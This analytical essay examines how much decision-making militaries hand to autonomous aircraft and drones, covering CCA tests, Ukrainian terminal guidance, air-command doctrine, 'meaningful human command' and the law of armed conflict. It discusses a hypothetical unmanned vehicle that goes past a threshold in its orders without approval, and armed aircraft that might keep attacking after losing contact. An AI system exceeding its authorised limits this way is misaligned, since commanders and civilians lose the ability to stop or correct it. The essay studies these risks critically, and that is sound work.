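The test suggests that a pilot can direct a CCA without steering it. But the test involved only one CCA, and a "high-level" directive could mean anything from "patrol here" to "attack that aircraft".

*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November, software called Hivemind flew several Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, both for the first time. Hivemind's maker, Shield AI, had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2021. The demonstration was a clear advance in coordination, but how much it proves about finding targets depends on whether the aircraft detected their opponents themselves or were given their positions, as the X-62A was.

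Larger exercises should be a better test, because many crews pursue their own tasks and not everything goes to plan. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September that CCA would join crewed aircraft in Exercise Emerald Flag. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of them are taking part in their largest evaluations so far.

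According to an Air Force caption in D'Urso's article, the YFQ-44A has also flown live-fire tests over the Mojave Desert. Such a test can show that a weapon leaves the aircraft safely and works. It would test the software's decision-making only if the software had to choose among possible targets.

The public tests suggest that CCA software does nearly all of the flying, most of the navigation within limits that a person sets, and a growing share of the coordination. There is much less evidence about how well it finds targets. On weapons, Military Times describes a concept in which pilots delegate tactical tasks but keep command authority, so the software may plan an attack while a person authorises the shot.

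That rule still leaves some decisions to the software. If a pilot approves an attack 90 seconds before the aircraft fires, the software has to keep checking that it is still tracking the same target. If the pilot approves the attack at the last moment, the software has less to decide, but the link to the pilot has to work until the aircraft fires.

Close control also creates a weakness. If one fighter pilot directs four CCA, an enemy who shoots down the pilot's aircraft may remove five aircraft from the battle, and jamming the links might send all four CCA home. Browne and colleagues expect enemies to focus on the controlling aircraft for this reason. Another crew could take over, as the bomber's crew did in Blair and Helms's story, but only with a working link to the CCA.

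### Programmes in other countries

Australia has given one of the clearest public accounts of how people and unmanned aircraft divide the work of an attack. In December 2025 Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an unmanned jet developed with the Australian air force, destroyed a flying target with an air-to-air missile. By Boeing's account, a crewed fighter tracked the target and shared the data, and the MQ-28 moved itself into a better firing position. An operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft then authorised the shot.

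Turkey's Kizilelma, an unmanned fighter made by Baykar, hit a jet-powered target a few days earlier. Baykar said the aircraft tracked the target with its own radar, so it did more of the target-finding than the MQ-28. Tracking a known target on a test range is still much easier than deciding which of several unknown aircraft is hostile.

The German company Helsing tested its Centaur software in a crewed Saab Gripen fighter in 2025. Centaur flew the aircraft in simulated long-range combat and told the pilot when to fire. Airbus and the American company Kratos have since flown their version of the Valkyrie in Europe for the first time. In 2022 Britain cancelled the demonstrator for its own unmanned combat aircraft, part of the LANCA project, before it had flown. In 2025 the RAF introduced StormShroud, a small unmanned aircraft that jams enemy radars and carries no weapons, so it raises fewer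 questions about who authorises an attack.

China displayed several types of unmanned combat jet at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, and later released video of one, the GJ-11, flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. Like the American formation flights of summer 2026, the video does not show that the fighter's crew was controlling the unmanned aircraft. China has published little about what its software decides.

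### Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine provides far more combat experience than any of these programmes, mostly with small, cheap aircraft. The most common attack aircraft is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which an operator steers into a target while watching video from its camera. The radio link often fails near the end of the flight, because jammers tend to be close to the things they protect and hills or buildings block the signal as the aircraft descends. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets.

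Both sides have responded with terminal guidance. The operator finds a vehicle, decides to attack it, flies towards it, marks it on the screen and locks on. Software then tracks the vehicle from one video frame to the next and steers the aircraft towards it for the last part of the flight, so the attack can continue after the operator loses the video.

The operator is "in the loop" when choosing the target but "out of the loop" once the link fails. After that, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target, or correct the software if smoke makes it lose the vehicle and follow another. The aircraft may act alone for only seconds, which leaves less time for things to change than a long search would.

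Published figures suggest that terminal guidance greatly improves hit rates, though the figures vary. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that it raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, a Ukrainian government technology programme, told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit with 30 to 50 per cent of their FPV drones and new pilots with as few as 10 per cent. He expected AI guidance to raise the rate to about 80 per cent.

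By Makarchuk's figures, the improvement would be eightfold for a poor beginner but less than twofold for a good unit. None of these numbers comes from a controlled trial. Skilled units may have received the new equipment first, and the result depends on whether the count includes flights that ended before the operator could lock on. The software plausibly helps, because it addresses a well-known cause of failure, but how much it helps is uncertain.

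Few of the aircraft had such software when these figures appeared. Bondar counted about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among the nearly two million that Ukraine acquired in 2024, or about 0.5 per cent. In 2025 Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits, equal to about 0.7 per cent of the roughly 4.5 million FPV drones Ukraine planned to buy that year. Other companies sell similar equipment and the share has probably grown, but at that time a person steered the great majority of these aircraft for the whole flight.

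Many units, first Russian and later Ukrainian, responded to jamming differently, by flying FPV drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jammers can't affect the cable, so the operator has a clear picture and full control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag. Its popularity suggests that these units cared about hitting the target and were happy to keep a person in control if the link held.

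Several claims of full autonomy go further than the evidence. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bombers at their bases with 117 small drones. The service said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes. The AI was a backup; people had spent many months planning the attacks and had chosen the bases and the types of aircraft to target.

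In 2023, the developers of the Ukrainian Saker Scout aircraft told *New Scientist* that it had carried out some attacks without an operator. This may be true, but the claim comes from the manufacturer. In 2021, many news outlets reported the first autonomous killing after United Nations investigators described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya as able to attack without a data link. The investigators had not established that a Kargu-2 chose and killed anyone by itself.

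In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian aircraft, the V2U, could search for and select its own targets, and that captured examples contained a powerful computing module made for AI. The hardware makes the claim plausible, but it can't show how often the aircraft picked its own targets in combat, or how often it picked correctly. A few months earlier, Bondar had concluded that fully autonomous weapons were still absent from the battlefield in Ukraine.

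### Has speed or lost communication driven adoption?

In Ukraine, militaries have adopted autonomy mainly because drones lose communication with their operators. With terminal guidance, an FPV drone's attack can succeed even after the link fails. The guidance does not make the drone faster or help its operator find a target sooner.

It can still raise tempo, because crews need fewer attempts to hit a target. If each attempt takes 20 minutes and 15 per cent succeed, a crew needs a little over two hours on average to score a hit. If 75 per cent succeed, the average falls to less than half an hour. Making decisions faster within each attempt could save much less time.

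A Ukrainian FPV drone with terminal guidance carries on towards its target if it loses its link, whereas the US Air Force's default for a CCA, as Kendall described it, is to return home. The difference makes sense because an FPV drone is cheap, already close to a marked target and unlikely to come back anyway. A CCA costs millions of dollars and can fire a missile at a distant target that might turn out to be a friendly aircraft or an airliner.

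The Air Force is buying CCA mainly because it wants more aircraft than it can afford to crew, not because of the quarter of a second that Byrnes emphasised. The aircraft need some autonomy because one pilot cannot steer several others while flying a fighter. Hunt similarly predicted in 2021 that jamming and the need to avoid overloading pilots would lead to more autonomy in Britain's LANCA. Reaction speed has mattered more in defence against missiles, where automatic guns have long been able to fire without a person approving each shot.

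The American default may be hard to keep in a long war, because it gives an enemy a strong reason to jam at the start of each attack. The Air Force could invest in links that are harder to jam. It could also let a CCA finish an attack that a pilot approved before the link failed, as FPV drones already do, but it would have to trust the software to follow the right aircraft for much longer and over a much greater distance.

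## Can mission command be extended to machines?

Mission command lets people act without waiting for new orders because they know what their commander wants to achieve. An unmanned aircraft that has lost its radio link could operate with the same freedom if it could keep working towards a purpose after its instructions stopped fitting the situation. But air forces have been careful about how much freedom they give even to human crews, largely because they have few aircraft and want to send them where they matter most.

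### Why air forces centralised control

In the First World War Britain divided its aircraft between the army and the navy. Each service used them mainly to support its own forces, which left too few to defend the country against Zeppelins and bombers. Byford's *How Well Do We Understand Air Command and Control?* describes how an official report identified the problem in 1917 and Britain created the RAF the following year to solve it.

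Byford, an RAF air commodore, gives a worse example from 1940. The French air force assigned its fighter squadrons to individual army formations. France had about as many fighters as Germany, but the Germans could concentrate theirs at the main points of attack. Some French squadrons stayed on the ground during battles they could see because the fighting was across a divisional boundary. If a country splits 40 fighters equally among four sectors and the enemy sends 30 to one of them, ten defenders face 30 attackers while the other 30 defenders are idle.

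Air forces left decisions during a mission to the crews for a more practical reason: headquarters couldn't reach them. In the Second World War, RAF Bomber Command had no reliable way to talk to hundreds of bombers over Germany. When radios improved, Bomber Command took back some control by having one pilot direct a raid from above the target, as Wing Commander Guy Gibson first did over the Möhne dam in 1943. Byford concludes that who decides should depend on whether headquarters can communicate with the aircraft and on who has the best information.

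The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of NATO doctrine still calls air assets expensive, vulnerable and scarce. That description fits a $30 million Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) well enough, but not a small drone cheap enough for an infantry company to lose one every day, so there is less reason to keep small drones under central control.

### The American change of 2021

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force rewrites basic doctrine, focuses on mission command, airpower evolution*, the service used the formula "centralized control, decentralized execution" for more than 45 years. In 2021 it adopted "centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution". The same revision cut its basic doctrine from 141 pages to 16.

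Coleman (2023) explains in *Distributed Control* that the old version kept all control at the centre and left only the flying and fighting to others, so it made no provision for crews losing contact with the centre. Mulgund, an adviser to the air force's operations staff, adds in *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower* that a powerful enemy would deliberately attack headquarters and networks. Mulgund also points out that a single headquarters would struggle to direct aircraft under plans to scatter them among small bases.

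Under the new formula, a wing that loses contact with headquarters can write its own orders for the next day, much as General Downer's wing in Turkey did in 1991.

This resilience costs money. Coleman, who commanded the air force's command and control wing, points out that distribution requires more people and buildings, or at least more systems, and that the new doctrine came with no extra budget. He wants software to do much of the staff work, so the reform already depends partly on machines.

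Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, the U.S. Air Force's 2023 manual on mission command, says history shows that the speed produced by decentralised execution is "the surest method to operate inside the enemy's decision cycle". It supports its argument with cases but doesn't compare how long centralised and decentralised forces take to decide.

Some of these cases suggest that delegation can make operations less predictable, rather than faster. In December 1972 Strategic Air Command, which was organised for nuclear war, planned most of its B-52 raids on North Vietnam from Nebraska. It sent formations towards Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude, and forbade crews to take evasive action on their bombing runs. The North Vietnamese shot down or damaged 24 bombers. Planners nearer the war might have saved some of them by varying the routes.

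The manual also praises General George Kenney, who commanded American air forces in the south-west Pacific in the Second World War. He assigned his task forces missions and areas, and left the detailed planning to commanders he trusted. He had little choice because of distance and poor communications, so his success is weak evidence about what a commander with good communications should do.

Byford describes a case that favours central control. Israeli pilots won in 1967 with great freedom of action, but in the fighting of 1969–70 the head of Israel's air force personally controlled engagements from a bunker. Israel was small enough for radio to reach all its aircraft. Soviet advisers often flew the Egyptian jets, so any shot might have had consequences far beyond the battle. Decentralised execution is probably faster when links are poor or headquarters has too much to decide, but these cases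 don't show that it is the "surest" method.

American practice has also lagged behind the doctrine. The foreword to the 2023 manual acknowledges that centralisation occurred "at all levels" in recent decades, even while the air force's own doctrine recommended the opposite. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) repeated this account but kept centralised control through the main air operations centre as the preferred method, with commanders to distribute control only under certain conditions.

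### Sharing information without centralising decisions

In 2013 British air doctrine changed a different part of the formula, replacing "decentralised execution" with "adaptive execution", which gives the decision to whoever understands the situation best. Byford says this will usually be someone close to the event, but a headquarters may decide when the stakes are very high or it knows more. For example, a politician usually has to give permission before a fighter pilot may shoot down a hijacked airliner over a city.

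In Libya in 2011, Typhoon pilots were convinced they could see government forces attacking civilians, and they asked to engage. Headquarters refused because it had recent reports from people on the ground that no government forces were there. The pilots had been watching two groups of rebels fight each other by mistake.

NATO's current formula, which Britain shares, is still centralised control with decentralised execution. The four versions divide the work as follows.

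| Doctrine | Who plans and coordinates | Who decides during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| United States before 2021 | One headquarters | Crews and others close to the fight |
| United States since 2021 | Subordinate commanders where conditions require it | Crews and others close to the fight |
| Britain in 2013 | One headquarters | Whoever understands the situation best |
| NATO today | One headquarters | Crews and others close to the fight |

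Galey (2026), in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, argues that treating centralisation and decentralisation as a choice confuses information with permission. Galey, a US Air Force major who directs air battles, wants everyone in the force to work from the same picture without having to ask before acting on it. He worries that a headquarters that can watch an attack live will be tempted to run it.

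Galey takes his terms from Charles Perrow, who studied why complicated systems fail. In a tightly coupled system, each step depends on the one before and there is little time to recover, so small faults spread. Suppose a plan requires a unit to get approval from headquarters at ten separate points, and the link has a 95 per cent chance of working each time. All ten requests will get through on about 60 per cent of missions. With three approvals, the figure is about 86 per cent. He therefore asks planners to write simpler plans as well as delegate more.

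His main case is the Battle of Britain. Radar stations and ground observers fed reports into a network that gave all of RAF Fighter Command a common picture. Sector stations then decided when to launch fighters and where to send them, without waiting for London. Byford uses the same battle as an example of *centralised* execution, because controllers on the ground made nearly all the decisions and pilots took over only once they could see the enemy.

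The two accounts mostly agree about what happened, though Galey describes it from London's viewpoint and Byford from the pilot's. The sector stations, which sat between the two, were a good place for the decision because they had the radar picture, which nobody could send to a pilot in 1940. An unmanned aircraft with a working data link can have that picture, but if an enemy jams the link, the aircraft is in much the same position as a 1940 pilot whose radio has failed.

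Jamming is a difficulty for Galey's scheme because it stops information as well as permission. He proposes settling as much as possible before the mission starts, by explaining the commander's intent and delegating authority. He would keep only a short list of decisions at the centre, such as those that carry a high risk of escalation, use extremely scarce assets or have irreversible strategic consequences. Anyone who wanted to add to the list would have to justify the addition.

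Galey's case for delegation concerns human judgement. It assumes that subordinates see a problem much as their commander does, and it is far from obvious that a machine can.

### From human control to human command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that machines can meet most of the requirements of mission command. It proposes replacing the phrase "meaningful human control", which has dominated the debate about autonomous weapons. The phrase has no agreed definition, but the paper takes it to mean that a person supervises a system closely enough to understand what it is doing, and has the means and time to step in.

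They object that such supervision needs a link that an enemy can jam, and that waiting for a person gives up much of the speed that autonomy offers. They also find it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy until they can hardly use it. Under "meaningful human command", a person would state the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leave the method to the machine. The machine could even divide its mission and delegate parts to other machines.

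S. K. Devitt had already used the phrase in 2023 for a scheme based on advance care directives, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. In the same way, a commander would approve certain actions in advance for certain situations. Hepworth and colleagues want something looser, closer to how officers brief one another.

Human officers already have a version of this in "command by negation", which Mulgund lists as part of decentralised execution. Under it, subordinates go ahead unless a superior forbids it. When the subordinate is a machine, this arrangement puts a human on the loop. Hepworth and colleagues go further by letting the machine continue when nobody is able to forbid it.

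They compare their own ratings with those that Robert Bunker gave in a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army.

| Principle of mission command | Can a machine meet it? Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, in the sense of working confidence |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
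| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Acceptance of risk | Yes | Yes |

They base the new ratings on recent advances in AI, a review of other research and a story they wrote. In the story, a commander under fire has to get a wounded soldier to hospital, but sending an aircraft is too dangerous. An unmanned ground vehicle proposes three routes. The commander picks the second, tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and asks it to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey.

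The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and simply informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the detour when the message finally arrives.

The story makes the proposal much easier to understand, but it can't show that a machine would meet the principles, because the vehicle's behavior is invented.

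### Intent and shared understanding

Commander's intent can be very short if subordinates already know enough. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lieutenant Colonel Brad Webb was on the American east coast with seven military helicopters. For a week he and his crews worked from a three-word order, "go help Americans", and flew to support rescuers at the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. They could do this because they knew who was likely to need help, which agencies to work with and how much danger a rescue justified.

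A machine has to get this background from its training or its orders. Sceptics object that a machine follows a specification without understanding the purpose behind it. Suppose a commander wants to keep reinforcements out of a town until dawn and orders an unmanned aircraft to attack military lorries on a bridge. If the lorries switch to a ferry three kilometres upstream, a pilot who knows the purpose will look there, but a machine that has only the specification will keep watching the bridge.

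One reply is that limits on place, time and target can convey enough of the commander's intent. The commander could let the aircraft attack military lorries anywhere within five kilometres of the bridge until 6 a.m. The aircraft could then attack the lorries at the ferry without knowing why they matter, and if it chose badly, the damage would stay within those limits.

This works if the reason for the attacks lasts as long as the permission to make them. If the two sides agree a ceasefire at 4 a.m. and jamming keeps the news from the aircraft, it may go on attacking for two hours. The commander could make the permission expire every 30 minutes unless someone renews it, but then an enemy could stop the attacks by jamming the renewal. The limits also have to describe the target by features that the aircraft's sensors can recognise. "Military lorry" may be clear enough on an army supply route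 but much less clear in a town where civilians drive similar vehicles.

The objection is weaker than it was when Bunker wrote, because AI systems can now often work out the purpose of a short instruction and might well think of the ferry. But a commander needs to know before take-off how the aircraft will interpret an order, including in situations that nobody has mentioned. Hepworth and colleagues concede that researchers measure only the human side of shared understanding, mostly with questionnaires, and that nobody has defined the machine's side for this purpose.

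In the story, the vehicle repeats its orders back to the commander, as a soldier would. That can catch a misheard instruction, but a machine might repeat an order perfectly and still apply it badly. A better check would be to ask it what it would do in a dozen awkward cases, such as a blocked road or a surrendering enemy, then run those cases in a simulator to see whether its actions match its answers.

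### Trust

Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine can't trust its commander, so they replace mutual trust with the commander's confidence in the machine. They may be right that the machine's inability to trust matters little. Human subordinates will stop taking chances if they don't trust their commander not to punish them for an honest mistake, but a machine doesn't need that reassurance because it has no career to protect.

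Confidence in a machine has to come mainly from testing. If an aircraft completes 300 realistic trials without a serious error, its operators can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 1 in 100. This estimate applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will try to create different ones. Some of the testing also has to be repeated after each significant software update. Aircraft running the same software might all make the same mistake on the same day, which human pilots rarely do.

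People may also trust a machine for bad reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following one sergeant because of a quirk in its software. The soldiers decide it likes him and begin to treat it like the platoon's dog. Treating it this way is harmless in itself, but soldiers who think a vehicle is loyal may expect it to behave loyally in a fight.

### Initiative and risk

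The US Air Force sets a demanding standard for disciplined initiative, the freedom to depart from orders that no longer fit. Its 2025 manual says that commanders should state what subordinates must and must not do, then let them use the rest of their authority as they see fit. It does not count permissions of the form "if this, then you can do that" as decentralised execution.

The air force's stated default for CCA, that an aircraft flies home if it loses contact, is such an if-then rule. The ground vehicle in the story comes closer to the air force's standard, because nobody had told it what to do about a fallen tree when the link was down. But it also went past a threshold in its orders without the guidance it had asked for, and nobody could have stopped it.

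That was sensible for an ambulance, since the extra delay was small and waiting would have been worse. Suppose an armed aircraft may attack only inside a certain area, and its target drives two kilometres past the boundary just as the link fails. By the same reasoning, the aircraft could follow, because destroying the target serves the mission's purpose. But the commander may have drawn the boundary there because of a refugee camp on the other side.

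A commander would therefore have to specify which limits the machine may relax and which it must always keep. It might be allowed to relax limits on travel time, for example, but not boundaries or restrictions on types of target. Human subordinates can often tell the difference without being told, and they can also refuse an order that has become plainly wrong. Letting a machine do less than its orders allow is much safer than letting it exceed them.

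Acceptance of risk is the only principle that both Bunker and Hepworth et al. say machines can fulfil without qualification. Their reason is that software can estimate risks and choose between them. But estimating a risk is different from deciding that it is worth taking. If an aircraft attacks 100 contacts that each have a 90 per cent probability of being hostile, about ten of its targets will not be hostile. That error rate might be acceptable if every contact is an unmanned aircraft over open sea, but it would be intolerable on an airline route.

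Software can apply the choice consistently once someone has specified how bad each kind of mistake would be. In the story, the commander decides how much risk to accept, and the vehicle only works out which actions stay within that limit. Under the air force's 2023 manual, human subordinates similarly can't accept more risk than their superior allows.

### Accountability

The table has no row for accountability, although mission command depends on it. Under the air force's rule, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues argue that machines don't create a gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads to their use. They would hold the military unit as a whole to account under its existing rules and rely less on whether one operator could have stepped in.

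Showing that people were involved is easier than deciding which of them was at fault. Suppose an unmanned aircraft attacks a school bus. The commander had set a wide area, the testers had never tried the software in snow, and the developers had recently changed how it weighs a vehicle's shape against its heat. All of them contributed, and each could reasonably have expected someone else to catch the problem. If a pilot had made a similar mistake, investigators could at least ask him what he saw and why he fired.

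Byford regards command as a human activity because a force can hold a person to account in a way that it can't hold a process. The air force warns that commanders who have to answer for things beyond their control tend to protect themselves by taking authority back. If they must answer for a machine whose actions they can't fully predict, many will probably set its limits so tightly that little initiative remains.

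### Cockpit or command centre

An air force that buys CCA has to decide who gives them their missions. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* compares control by a pilot flying nearby with control by a headquarters, and concludes that the better choice depends on the mission. A pilot can react faster to a change in the fight, while a headquarters sees more of the campaign and can move aircraft to where they are most needed.

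| Mission | Who directs the CCA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting enemy fighters or attacking air defences | Pilot | The enemy reacts quickly and in unexpected ways |
| Defending an area against aircraft and missiles | Command centre or radar aircraft | The CCA must work with ships and missile batteries |
| Planned attacks on supply lines | Command centre | Staff choose and time the targets across the campaign |
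| Searching an area for targets to attack | Pilot | Nobody knows in advance where the targets are |
| Supporting troops in contact with the enemy | Controller on the ground | The controller can see the ground battle |

This approach is close to Britain's adaptive execution because it gives authority to whoever has the best information for the job. It is based on invented scenarios rather than exercise results, but it could serve as a starting point for exercises.

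In one scenario, two F-35s each lead four CCA and meet more enemy aircraft than expected. The flight leader orders the CCA to jam and harass the enemy while the F-35s pull back. She can do this quickly because planners have prepared a set of missions that she can assign with little effort. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a YFQ-44A, which suggests that this sort of control is now practical, at least with one aircraft.

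Prepared missions are also a sensible way to convey intent, because planners can attach limits to each one and test it beforehand. A "jam and harass" mission might allow the CCA to transmit and manoeuvre but not to fire. The pilot judges which mission fits, and the software works out how to fly it. In this modest form of mission command, the machine has some freedom over method but almost none over purpose.

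CSIS says that people will remain "in the loop" on attacks against supply lines because they will encode the rules of engagement. That stretches the term, because someone who writes rules before take-off isn't approving each attack and may not know when one happens. If the CCA can fire under those rules without further human approval, a person is on the loop at most, and out of it once the link fails.

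In another scenario, enemy fighters threaten a valuable aircraft hundreds of kilometres away, and the command centre diverts the CCA to protect it. The F-35s continue their mission at greater risk. Diverting the CCA may be the right choice for the campaign, but the pilots may have gone into the fight only because they expected to have the CCA with them. CCA that have flown 300 kilometres away need 20 minutes to return at 900 kilometres an hour.

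The CCA would also need a rule for whose order to follow if the pilot objected to one from the command centre. A human wingman who received conflicting orders could ask both sides to resolve the conflict, or could stay if he saw that his leader was already under attack. For CCA, commanders would have to decide before take-off whose orders take precedence. They might let the command centre reassign the aircraft until the pilot reports contact with the enemy, and require the pilot's agreement after that.

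## Which decisions do states keep for people, and at what moment?

Nearly every government with a modern air force promises that people will stay in control of its weapons. These promises can mean very different things, depending on when a person makes the decision. If an air force sends an unmanned aircraft to destroy mobile missile launchers near a town, for example, a person could make that decision at several moments.

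| Moment | What a person can decide | What the person can't yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | What the software may treat as a launcher, and what it does when it is unsure | Where anyone will use it |
| Planning | The area, the hours and the types of target | Who will be there when the aircraft arrives |
| Launch | Whether to send the aircraft today | What the aircraft will find |
| Choice of target | Whether this vehicle is a launcher | Whether the scene will stay the same |
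| Release of the weapon | Whether to fire now | What will happen while the weapon is in flight |
| Flight of the weapon | Whether to call off the attack | Very little, if the video link works |

A higher tempo tends to push the decision towards the top of the table. If approval takes eight minutes and a launcher will drive away in five, a commander who wants to hit it has to give permission before anyone has found it. The attack is still under human control in a sense, but the commander has approved a type of target in an area and never considered this particular vehicle.

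### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of armed conflict has no treaty specifically about autonomous weapons. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as binding custom. An attacker has three main duties:

- Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or their property.
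- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions are practical steps to protect civilians, such as doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing a weapon that will do them less harm.

Proportionality is probably the hardest of these decisions to hand over to software, because the value of a target changes during a campaign. Destroying a radar may justify some risk to civilians the night before a major air attack, but very little a week later, when the radar no longer protects anything. Software can estimate how many people are nearby, but a person has to judge how much the radar matters at the time of the strike.

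The protocol places its main precautionary duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so a judgment made during planning can count. But it also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack, even after launch, if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

Lawyers can read the duty to cancel an attack in two ways when nobody is monitoring the weapon. On the lenient reading, a commander whose weapon has no data link has broken no rule, because no reason to cancel has become apparent to anyone. On the strict reading, a commander who could feasibly have kept a link but chose not to has failed to take precautions. The strict reading fits the rule's purpose better, since otherwise a force could avoid the duty by choosing not to monitor its weapons.

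What people must decide also depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a commander sends an aircraft to hit up to ten launchers over six hours. If the whole flight is one attack, the commander can compare the total harm with the total advantage. Nine launchers might stand in empty fields and the tenth beside a clinic, and the total could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the tenth strike alone. If each strike is a separate attack, someone must have judged the strike on the tenth launcher or set limits that would have ruled it out.

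### How long a judgment stays valid

Armed forces have long accepted some delay between the decision to strike and the impact. A Tomahawk cruise missile flying 1,600 kilometres at about 880 kilometres an hour arrives nearly two hours after launch, and early versions could not be redirected on the way. Commanders accepted the delay because they were attacking particular buildings, which do not move, and staff could study who was likely to be nearby when the missile arrived.

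A judgment goes out of date much faster in a busy place. If civilian vehicles arrive at random, on average once every *T* minutes, the chance that at least one has arrived *t* minutes after a person last checked is:

chance = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

The table applies this formula to two invented scenes.

| Time since the last check | Road near a town, one civilian vehicle every 30 minutes | Open sea, one civilian vessel every 50 hours |
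|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3% | 0.03% |
| 10 minutes | 28% | 0.3% |
| 2 hours | 98% | 4% |

The figures overstate the danger because some of the vehicles will have driven on before the weapon lands. Still, a two-hour-old judgment may be good enough at sea, though it is nearly worthless on the road.

The target's legal status can also change. A soldier who surrenders, or is too badly wounded to fight, is protected from that moment. Software that recognises a soldier by uniform or body heat may miss the change. A warship can also surrender, but it does not become a civilian vessel.

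A person who watches a weapon until impact may still see a problem too late to act on it. In April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. By NATO's account, a passenger train came into view less than a second before impact, too late for the crew to steer the bomb away. A second bomb also hit the train, and at least ten people died. With more warning, crews can sometimes divert a laser-guided weapon by moving the laser spot to empty ground, which they call "shifting cold".

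### Design and testing

American policy starts with the design of the weapon. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that no single level of judgment suits every situation.

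Developers have to test these weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The directive exempts some human-supervised defensive systems from this review, including those that protect bases and ships from very fast or very numerous attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

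The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the approval process, but it set no major new limits. Much of the protection therefore comes from testing and review, which take place long before anyone knows what situations the weapon will face.

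In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, and no revised text seems to have been published since. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

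The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but it does not use the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A person who can call off an attack has that ability, but so might one who sees a bad outcome and changes the settings before the next flight. If the update relied on this definition alone, it could allow much later and weaker control than the 2023 directive does.

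Other proposals for the update concern what it should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor reports, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. At present, a crewed bomber that attacks a list of targets chosen by software would not count as an autonomous weapon. CSIS has a good point, because a mistake in the list can do as much damage as a mistake by the aircraft.

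Australia and NATO also rely partly on decisions made during development. In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, Australia described a system of control that runs from design, testing and legal review through training and rules of engagement to evaluation after each action. It presented these layers as working together, so a weapon could be under control even if nobody supervised every moment of its use. In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The strategy has no rule on whether a person must choose each target, so the member states decide.

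Additional Protocol I also requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. One thorough check of a bomb may be enough for decades, but an unmanned aircraft's software may change every month, and each change could affect what the aircraft treats as a target.

### Planning and launch

Britain places much of its human control at the planning stage. The UK Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it did not intend to develop armed autonomous aircraft. Under NATO's definition, an aircraft that chooses its own route towards a goal is autonomous, so this statement would seem to rule out an armed aircraft like the American CCA. But British officials have often used "autonomous" only for machines that work with no human involvement, and under that definition the statement rules out much less.

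The ministry's AI policy of June 2022 is a better guide to what Britain would allow. It rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The government has since kept to this approach and declined to adopt a formal definition of an autonomous weapon. In 2024 the RAF published a strategy for "autonomous collaborative platforms", which it wants to fly routinely with crewed aircraft by 2030. An armed version could fit the 2022 policy if a person set its targets, area and hours of operation.

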